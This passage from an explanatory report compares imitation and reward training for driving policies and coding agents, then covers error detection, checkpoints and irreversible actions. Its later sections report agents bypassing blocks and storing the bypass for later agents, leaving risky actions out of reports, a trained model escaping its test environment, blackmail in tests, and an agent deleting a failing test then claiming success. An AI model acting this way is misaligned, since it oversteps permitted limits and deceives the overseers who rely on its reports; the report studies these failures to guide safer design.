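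Another drawback of recorded labels is that they show only one of the things a driver might have done. Hwang, Om and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flow-ERD* that methods such as CAT-K pull the model towards that one outcome and may reduce errors partly by narrowing its behaviour. A simulator full of such drivers would give a driving policy less varied practice.

### Combining imitation with rewards

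A reward can apply in any situation, including those where the recording is no longer a useful guide. In 2022, Waymo researchers combined the two on more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{own runs}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

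The right-hand term is behaviour cloning, weighted by $\lambda$. The left-hand term is the total reward $R$ in the policy's own runs, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. Both terms affect what the policy learns near the recorded situations, but what it learns far from them depends mainly on the reward.

Lu and colleagues used a simple reward that is zero while the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and from the edge of the road, and falls as the car gets closer. At 40 cm from another car, it is −0.6. They left everything else, such as lane choice and smooth steering, to imitation. The table shows policies trained on the most difficult 10% of the recordings. A failure means that the car collided or left the road within a ten-second test.

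| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all tests | Distance covered, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Rewards only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and rewards | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

Combining imitation with a reward helped most in the hardest situations, where human examples are rare. Across all tests, closed-loop imitation without a reward did about as well. The combined policy also covered less ground, because its reward only penalised danger and did not encourage progress. Adding a small reward for progress largely solved this, but a large one made the driving less safe.

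Recent systems combine imitation and reinforcement learning in very different proportions. *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to a driving competition that first learned by imitation and then practised in the simulator AlpaSim. Reinforcement learning trained 0.54 million new weights and left the cloned policy's 48.3 million unchanged. A penalty also kept the new policy's choices close to the cloned policy's.

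At the other extreme, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, started with an untrained policy and had it drive every vehicle in simulated traffic for the equivalent of 63 years. This is called *self-play* because the policy practises with copies of itself. The policy earned +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. This reward doesn't require human-like driving, and the policy learned to squeeze through narrow gaps where a person would wait.

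Cornelisse and colleagues then added a penalty for departing from a policy cloned from 30 minutes of human driving. In tests among replayed human traffic, the penalty reduced the share of runs with an at-fault collision from 2.1% to 0.7%. A CAT-K model trained on 52 days of human driving caused collisions in 1.6% of runs. However, cars left the road more often with the penalty, in 1.4% of runs compared with 0.6% without it. Thirty minutes of driving is far too little to learn to drive from, but the cloned policy was still useful because it supplied human conventions and self-play provided the practice in getting out of trouble.

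*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses self-play with DAgger instead of rewards, to reduce the amount of practice needed. The paper argues that self-play produces many dangerous encounters that almost never occur in recordings of human drivers.

### Gaps in rewards and simulators

A policy can exploit any difference between the reward and what its designers wanted. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The simulator represented each red light as a line across the lane leading into the junction, with a penalty for crossing it. They reviewed 110 red-light violations by one policy in CARLA, and in about 16% of them the policy had driven round the end of the line through the oncoming lane.

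Most of the other red-light violations occurred because CARLA and the training reward defined a violation differently. CARLA counts one if the light turns red before the car is fully inside the junction, even if the car has already crossed the line, but the training reward did not penalize this. The reward also had no penalty for running stop signs, so the policy stopped at them only when another vehicle was coming. In 14% of the 117 stop-sign violations reviewed, the policy failed to stop and caused a dangerous situation.

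Lim and colleagues report similar gaps. Their labels omit traffic lights, so the policy can drive through a red one, and it chooses paths without accounting for passenger comfort. Imitation can fill such gaps because human drivers stop at red lights even if no engineer has written a rule for it.

Simulators also differ from real traffic. Lu and colleagues replayed recorded traffic, which cannot react. In a sample of 40 failures by their combined policy, 15 were collisions in which a replayed car hit the policy's car after the policy had departed from the recorded drive. Some of these would not happen in real traffic, because the other driver would brake. A policy trained among such cars may therefore learn to avoid manoeuvres that would be safe on real roads.

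Waymo (2026) says that simulators which reconstruct a recorded scene break down visually when the simulated route strays too far from the original. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* makes the same criticism. Both companies now use world models trained on large video collections. Waymo's can generate a tornado or an elephant on the road, which its cars may never have recorded. But a generated elephant only has to look plausible, and it may not behave like a real one. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that some experts doubt whether such data match reality closely enough.

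Random variation in the simulator helps a policy cope with inaccuracies. Sisask and colleagues multiplied every steering and acceleration command by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1 that differed from car to car. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond differently, because they steered too much or too little.

### Rewards for whole texts

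Ranzato and colleagues applied the same idea to text in 2015. Their model wrote a whole sentence, received a score for it, and became more or less likely to write such sentences. With $R(\tau)$ for the reward of a run $\tau$ and $b$ for the average reward on the same task, the change to the model's weights follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\big(R(\tau)-b\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

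Behaviour cloning would use this sum to make the actions in a run more likely. Here, the actions are the model's own, and the weight $R(\tau)-b$ is positive for runs that are better than usual and negative for worse ones. The states $s_t$ also come from the model's own runs. If the training tasks resemble the real ones, the model therefore meets the same distribution of situations in training and in use, which removes the mismatch behind exposure bias.

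The model can learn to recover from a mistake without seeing anyone demonstrate it. For example, a coding agent might start with the wrong module in half of its runs and then reconsider in a fifth of those.

| What happens in the run | Share of runs | Chance of success | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right module | 50% | 60% | +0.23 |
| Wrong module, then reconsiders | 10% | 50% | +0.13 |
| Wrong module, carries on | 40% | 5% | −0.32 |

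The agent succeeds in 37% of runs overall, so $b=0.37$. Training makes reconsidering more likely after a wrong start. It also makes a wrong start less likely, because the two lower rows together have an average weight of −0.23.

Ranzato and colleagues could not start with an untrained model, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{80}$ sequences of 20 words, and random ones almost never earn a useful score. They started with a model trained by teacher forcing, applied rewards only to the last few words of each sentence, and gradually extended the rewards back to cover the whole sentence. With greedy decoding, the resulting model beat both teacher forcing and scheduled sampling in summarisation, translation and image captioning. But the reward measured how many words and phrases the output shared with a human reference text, so the model was still learning to imitate, now at the level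 of the whole text.

If a task has a checkable answer, a model can be trained on it without a reference text. A program can determine the reward by comparing a mathematical result with the known answer or running tests on code, regardless of how the model reached its answer. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek presented R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason from such rewards directly after pretraining, without example solutions. Its reasoning came to include passages that re-examined earlier steps.

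Rewards can also directly train a model to correct its own mistakes. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, in which a model answers a question, then tries again without being told whether it was right. The reward includes a bonus for correcting a wrong first answer. Without the bonus, the model could get just as much reward by improving its first answer and repeating it.

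After training, the model's second attempts at a set of mathematics problems were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first. It corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5%. The rate at which it changed correct answers to wrong ones fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, so most of the benefit came from learning when to leave an answer unchanged.

The same study compared SCoRe with supervised training on pairs of wrong and corrected answers. The supervised training worked nearly as well as SCoRe for repairing programs from a fixed collection, but it made the model worse at correcting programs it had just written. The same pattern appeared in driving, where practice on artificial displacements did not always help a policy with its own errors.

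### Sparse rewards and weak starting points

A reward at the end of an attempt contains little information. If an agent solves a task once in 1,000 attempts and makes eight attempts per round, all eight fail in 99.2% of rounds. In those rounds, every attempt's reward equals the average, so every attempt gets zero weight and the agent learns nothing. This is probably one reason GRPO hardly improved the small coding agents in Li, Qiang and colleagues' comparison.

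When some runs succeed, the reward does not identify which steps were responsible. In a run of 16,000 tokens, every token gets the same weight, including those in a mistake that the agent later repaired. These effects average out only over many runs. Lauffer and colleagues had to filter out looping runs that had all passed their tests, which shows the danger of using a small number of runs. Engineers can give rewards more often, as Lim and colleagues do by scoring each half-second of driving, but they then have to decide in advance what counts as good progress.

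Training with rewards also depends on what the model already does. If the agent in the table never reconsidered, there would be no runs in which it did so to reinforce. In Gandhi and colleagues' number puzzles, rewards helped a model much more once it had imitated examples of self-correction, which gave it behaviour that rewards could strengthen.

Tests for code can be incomplete. An agent rewarded for passing them might write code that handles only the tested inputs, or change the tests, and so learn to hide mistakes instead of correcting them. Penalising changes to the tests would discourage the second behaviour but not the first.

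### How much training is still imitation

All large language models still begin by predicting text, so imitation accounts for most of their training data. A 1,000-word document gives a model over 1,000 predictions to learn from, while a pass-or-fail test gives it at most one bit of information per run.

Imitation also remains part of later training. DeepSeek trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, first on several thousand example solutions, then with rewards, then on about 800,000 further examples, and finally with rewards again. An earlier version of the model had written most of those 800,000 examples. DeepSeek also trained smaller models on these examples alone, without rewards. This recipe is nearly two years old, and the share of reward training in leading agents has probably grown since. The exact share is hard to establish, partly because it depends on whether one measures data, computing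 time or changes in behaviour.

For learning to recover from mistakes, the source of the examples matters more than their share. People edit their mistakes out of what they publish, but a model trained with rewards often leaves its corrections in its reasoning, as Tsui's word counts suggest. An agent that only imitates such runs can still learn from recoveries. The assumption that agents learn mainly from people who hide their mistakes therefore fits pretraining well, but fits later training much less well.

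The training of driving systems has changed in a similar way. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in simulation as a regular part of training, and reports that there is now far more data from cars driving themselves than from human drivers.

### Situations missing from the training environments

Training with rewards removes the mismatch between the expert's situations and the learner's only in the environments where the learner practises. A policy can become very good at recovering from mistakes in those environments and still fail in others. Sisask and colleagues' cars sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns in CARLA even when there was room to continue, probably because the map of Tartu had contained few such turns.

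One advantage of a coding agent over a driving policy is that it can practise in a real codebase with real tools, without simulated physics. But engineers cannot copy a company's customers or live database as easily, and training favours tasks that a program can score within a reasonable time. An agent may get little practice with mistakes that no test detects or that cause trouble only a week later. If the agent deletes a database in training, it loses a reward, and the engineers restore the database before the next run. If every failed run receives the same reward, the agent has no reason to treat this mistake as worse than a spelling error that makes a test fail.

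As an agent improves in training, it can also get less practice at recovering from mistakes. If it makes a certain mistake in one run out of 10,000, a million runs give it only about 100 chances to learn to correct it. That is enough while the mistake stays rare, but in a new setting, such as an unfamiliar programming language, the agent may make the mistake in one run out of ten. Training to refuse harmful requests has the same weakness, as described in an earlier section.

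Skills learned from rewards often transfer to new tasks. The thinking models that did not self-condition in the running-sum task had probably never trained on that exact task. However, wrong draft solutions to difficult problems still misled a model from the same family.

Waymo collects missing situations from real traffic. Its Critic software searches the cars' driving for poor decisions. Waymo then generates a better alternative for each one, trains on it, and tests the new policy in simulation before using it on the road. This is in effect DAgger with software as the expert, and it covers the situations that the cars actually reach. The developer of a coding agent could do the same with runs from everyday use, but would first need another way to identify which runs went wrong, because they lack the hidden tests that score runs in training.

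## Detecting errors in use, stopping and undoing them

Training cannot prepare a policy for every situation, so engineers also build safeguards that act while it runs. Some hand control to a person or another program, while others stop the system or return it to an earlier state. All of them depend on detecting that something has gone wrong.

### Asking for help while driving

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, introduced SafeDAgger, in which a second network determines when a driving policy should hand control to an expert. The expert takes over when this network predicts that the policy's steering differs from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. The network's input is the policy's internal summary of the camera image. It is trained on recordings that include the expert's steering, so it can make this prediction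 on the road without the expert's steering.

In a racing simulator, a cloned policy drove poorly alone but completed its laps without trouble when the detector could hand control to the expert. The expert drove 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. The detector seemed to react mainly to other cars and sharp bends, which are easier to recognise than the right steering angle. The handovers also supplied training data, as in the takeover methods described earlier, and after three rounds of training the policy no longer needed help.

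The expert in this experiment was a program that could take over at once. Zhang and Cho also trained a detector to predict the policy's errors one second ahead, with similar results. But a person who is looking elsewhere may need more than a second to take over, and a car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres each second.

*Ensemble disagreement* is another warning signal, which Kelly and colleagues used to estimate risk. Engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. On a familiar road, five networks might all output steering values between 0.01 and 0.03. Beside the kerb, where the data do not determine how to steer, their outputs might range from −0.3 to 0.4.

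Networks can also agree on a wrong action. If they have all learned from the same recordings that a stationary car stays where it is, none of them will pull away, and their agreement will look like confidence. A wrong running total in a language model's text is similarly hard to detect, because the text still looks familiar.

### False alarms and missed failures

Any such detector needs a threshold. Suppose a car drives for 28 hours, or about 10,000 stretches of ten seconds, and its policy would fail in 20 of them. A low threshold catches 95% of the failures but gives false alarms in 5% of the harmless stretches, while a high one catches 60% and gives false alarms in 0.2%.

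| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| False alarms | 499 | 20 |
| Requests for help per hour | about 19 | about 1 |
| Share of requests that are justified | 4% | 38% |

The low threshold prevents seven more failures but leads to 486 more requests, or about 70 for each failure prevented. It is therefore worth using if one failure is worse than about 70 requests, which is easily true of a collision but may not be true of a clumsy lane change.

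This calculation assumes that the driver responds equally well to every request. With the low threshold, 24 of every 25 alarms are false, and a driver who has learned this may react slowly to the real one. A better detector would improve both columns, whereas moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other.

### Stopping a car

Gammelli and colleagues point out that autonomous robots cannot rely on continuous human supervision to handle every unexpected event. A driverless car therefore needs a way to respond when nobody takes over. The engineering standard SAE J3016 defines a *minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car might pull onto the hard shoulder, or stop in its lane if it can no longer steer reliably.

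Stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may cause the collision it was meant to prevent, so a false alarm that stops the car there is much more dangerous than one that only prompts a request for help. Stopping should also not depend entirely on the policy that has just failed, because a policy that has drifted into situations missing from its training data may be no better at pulling over than at driving on.

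A coding agent can usually stop more easily than a car, because its files stay as they are while it waits. But an agent halfway through moving a customer database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new one. Just as a car may need to reach the hard shoulder before it stops, the agent may need several more steps to reach a consistent state.

### When an agent should ask

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission at each turn. Anthropic reports that users approved roughly 93% of these requests and that it found the approach fallible. The high approval rate could come from careful users with a reliable agent or from users who clicked without reading. Either way, most requests took up users' time without stopping anything.

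An agent could ask only when a mistake would be expensive. If $p$ is the probability that an action is wrong, $C$ the cost of the mistake and $a$ the cost of asking, asking pays when

$$p\,C>a$$

Suppose a question takes five minutes of a person's time. If a wrong edit takes ten minutes to find and undo, asking saves time on average only when the edit is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong deletion destroys ten hours of work, asking saves time on average once the chance of error exceeds about 0.8%. Whether the agent should ask therefore depends on how easily the action can be reversed as well as on how confident the agent is.

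The formula is only as reliable as the estimate of $p$, and earlier sections gave reasons to distrust an agent's own estimate. Models often leave errors in their own text that they would correct in a user's, and agents in failed runs rarely acted on evidence of a mistake.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, therefore do not rely on the agent alone. The agent can request a review when it thinks it is stuck, and a language model also reviews the run at intervals. The reviewer receives simple warning signs, such as repeated actions and steps that had no effect, and decides whether the agent should continue or go back. It also gives an urgency $\rho$ between 0 and 1, which sets the number of steps until the next scheduled review:

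$$L=L_{\min}+(1-\rho)(L_{\max}-L_{\min})$$

If reviews can be 5 to 20 steps apart, the next review comes after 8 steps at an urgency of 0.8 and after 17 at an urgency of 0.2. Yu and colleagues face the same trade-off as the car's engineers, since going back too early cuts off an approach that might have worked and going back too late lets errors build up.

### Restoring a saved state

A coding agent, unlike a car that has hit the kerb, can often return to its state before a mistake, because software can save the agent's files and prefix before each action and restore both later. This saved state, called a *checkpoint*, reduces the harm from a single mistake, which is what the recoverability parameter measures.

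Restoring the agent's history and the world together avoids the contradictions between them that caused problems for the agents in Pakhomov and colleagues' experiments. But restoring both completely also removes everything the agent learned from its failed attempt, so it may make the same mistake again.

Yu and colleagues keep a separate memory that survives the restoration. It may record that a library lacks a function, which is still true, but it must not list the library as currently installed, because the restoration has removed it. To choose a checkpoint, a language model first narrows down the part of the run that probably caused the failure. It then picks the latest checkpoint there at which the cause is absent, to preserve as much good work as possible. Across three sets of long tasks, the method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points.

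*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared restoration with other ways of handling failure on 82 engineering tasks. Each task had a hidden list of requirements, and after every submission the agent learned which requirement it had failed first. When the agents carried on from where they were, GPT-5.4 completed 62% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 mini 34%. Their progress also levelled off earlier than with the other strategies.

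Both models did best when they could choose a checkpoint, return to it and continue with a summary of the failed attempt. This worked better than starting over with notes on earlier attempts or having another model veto unsafe actions. The vetoes made GPT-5.4 do markedly worse than it did when it simply carried on.

Tests revealed the agents' failures, so the experiment shows the value of being able to go back more clearly than the value of being able to notice an error. In everyday use, an agent that fails to notice its errors may never go back, even if it has excellent checkpoints.

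### Actions that cannot be undone

Checkpoints can restore only what the software controls. AgentRewind restores the files in the agent's workspace, but it cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues more generally that an agent's context can always be restored to an earlier state, but the outside world can be only partly restored. It divides actions into those that leave the world unchanged, those that another action can reverse, and those with no remedy or one that costs too much.

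| Action | What a later action can do |
|---|---|
| Editing a file under version control | restore the old version exactly |
| Booking a room | cancel it, perhaps for a fee |
| Paying an invoice twice | request a refund, which may take weeks or fail |
| Sending a confidential email | apologise, though the recipient has read it |
| Deleting the only copy of a database | nothing |

*Compensation* is a better word than undoing for the middle rows, since the later action repairs some of the damage without restoring the original state. *POLAR* (2026) describes agent systems that borrow this idea from a 1987 method for long database operations. One of them, SagaLLM, prepares a compensating action for every step in advance and, after a failure, runs these actions in reverse order. The order matters. For example, an agent that created a customer account and then made a booking in it must cancel the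 booking before deleting the account.

Restoring a checkpoint can even make an agent repeat an outside action. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, makes an unrelated mistake and returns to a checkpoint from before the payment. Its prefix no longer mentions the payment, so it pays again. Payment software often blocks a second identical request, but the agent may word the new one differently. In experiments, *ACRFence* (2026) found that agents produce different calls after a restoration and so get past checks for duplicates. It proposes having a small language model compare the meaning of each new irreversible call with that of the earlier ones. For the same reason, the summary an agent carries back from a failed attempt should list every outside action it took.

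Engineers can also delay irreversible actions. If an email program holds each message for ten minutes before sending it, the agent can still reverse a mistake during that time. Moving deleted files to a recycle bin first also keeps them recoverable. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions. Cutting access prevents such actions altogether, but an agent that books rooms or answers customers cannot work without it.

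### Recovering the task and recovering safely

An agent recovers the task if it reaches its goal despite a setback. It recovers safely if it also does only what the user has allowed and leaves no new damage. The success rates reported by Yu and colleagues and by Zhuang and colleagues measure only whether the agent reached its goal.

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do to get past an obstacle. They gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file, and simulated an ordinary error, such as a missing file, a web page that did not load or a refusal of permission. Nobody tried to trick the agents. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%), the agent did something the researchers rated medium or high risk, such as searching private files, getting round an access limit or emailing a stranger. The agents left about half of these actions out of their final reports.

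One agent running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to load a data file that had never existed. It worked out that something was blocking the website, wrote down what it had found, and stopped. A setting that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal then prompted it to continue. The agent bypassed the block in two ways and saved the instructions for doing so in a memory that later agents would read.

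Even reading a file can have consequences that nobody can undo. While Jha and colleagues were preparing their study, an agent failed to find a text file on a researcher's website and instead read every text file in the researcher's public code repositories. One contained a safety test with questions about biological weapons. The agent's OpenAI account was soon blocked, and the matter eventually reached campus security. *Revisable by Design* assumes that an action which changes nothing never needs reversing, but that assumption can fail when someone is monitoring what the agent reads.

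Every one of these runs contained an error and many of the tasks were impossible by permitted means, so the 65% is not an estimate for everyday work. A language model graded the runs, but human experts agreed with its categories in 96.5% of the cases they checked. In 406 successful runs without simulated errors, the grader found only one action of medium severity and none of high severity.

Tests may also make agents look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test measured substantially improved its behaviour if the description was correct and substantially worsened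 it if not.

Across several OpenAI models in Jha and colleagues' tests, five of the 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour became steadily more common as the models became more capable, and more thinking did not reduce the overall rate. Runs with unsafe behaviour were longer on average, so an engineer could end any run that takes unusually many steps. In a preliminary analysis, this prevented some unsafe behaviour but also stopped many agents that would have finished their task properly.

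### Learning to persist

Training with rewards can teach an agent to persist when it should stop. Suppose a task is impossible by permitted means, but a forbidden workaround succeeds one time in ten. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for anything else, including an honest report of failure, the workaround earns 0.1 on average, so training reinforces it.

A reward of 0.2 for an honest report would reverse the order, but an agent that could get this reward on any task would also give up whenever its chance of success fell below 20%. Engineers can avoid this by rewarding reports only on tasks they know to be impossible, and by penalising forbidden workarounds even when they succeed.

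Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions of this general kind, including working around restrictions and submitting a form on a real website. Anthropic judged their real-world impact to be minimal. The actions alone are not enough to determine whether imitation caused them. A model might work around a restriction because people in its training text do so, or because such workarounds earned rewards.

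In earlier and more serious incidents, Claude models entered real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents partly to training with rewards and does not mention imitation of human text as a cause. The company suspects that flawed training environments were one of the causes, especially those that a model could solve only by cheating. It adds that security tests favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and that agents are more likely to leave the permitted area when a task has no solution.

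Anthropic tested this suspicion by training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Before this training, the same model did not behave as badly. The experiment shows that rewards can produce such behaviour, but not how much they contributed to the real incidents.

Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports another case, in which Anthropic did trace Claude's blackmail in tests to internet writing that portrays AI as evil. Imitating a bad example in this way differs from compounding error, which begins when a model departs from a good one.

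An agent may notice a danger and still not stop. In a later assessment of the security incidents, Anthropic edited one record to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but continued the attack. In some of the original incidents, however, the models had tried to end the task.

### What a recovery demonstration should contain

A recovery demonstration for a car beside the kerb needs to show only the steering that leads back to the lane, but one for an agent has to show more. Suppose an agent cleaning up a customer database deletes 40 records that it takes for duplicates. A useful demonstration would continue as follows.

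1. The agent compares the number of customers before and after, finds that it has fallen too far, and traces the difference to its own command.
2. It pauses the rest of the clean-up, so that the mistake does not spread.
3. It restores the records from a backup and checks that all 40 have returned.
4. It discovers that the deletion had already sent each customer a farewell email, which it cannot take back.
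5. It tells the user what it did, what it has restored and what it could not undo, and leaves the decision about an apology to the user.

The report in the last step needs its own examples, because agents often leave it out or get it wrong. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. One agent deleted a failing test it had not managed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. If a demonstration ends in a working program but conceals a step like this, an agent trained on it learns to do the same.

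Other demonstrations should end without a solution. An agent that lacks permission to open a file should say so and stop, even if it has found a way round the restriction. Common ways of selecting training data remove these examples. Lauffer and colleagues kept only runs that passed every test, which makes sense for teaching an agent to fix bugs but excludes every run that rightly ended early. Engineers would have to keep such runs and judge them by whether the agent was right to stop.

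The data also need similar-looking cases where the agent should continue, such as a missing file that the user has moved to the next folder. Otherwise the agent may learn to give up at any error message, much as Ye and colleagues' models may have learned to go back from correct steps. A pair of examples that differ only in what the user has permitted would most directly teach the agent when to stop and when to continue.
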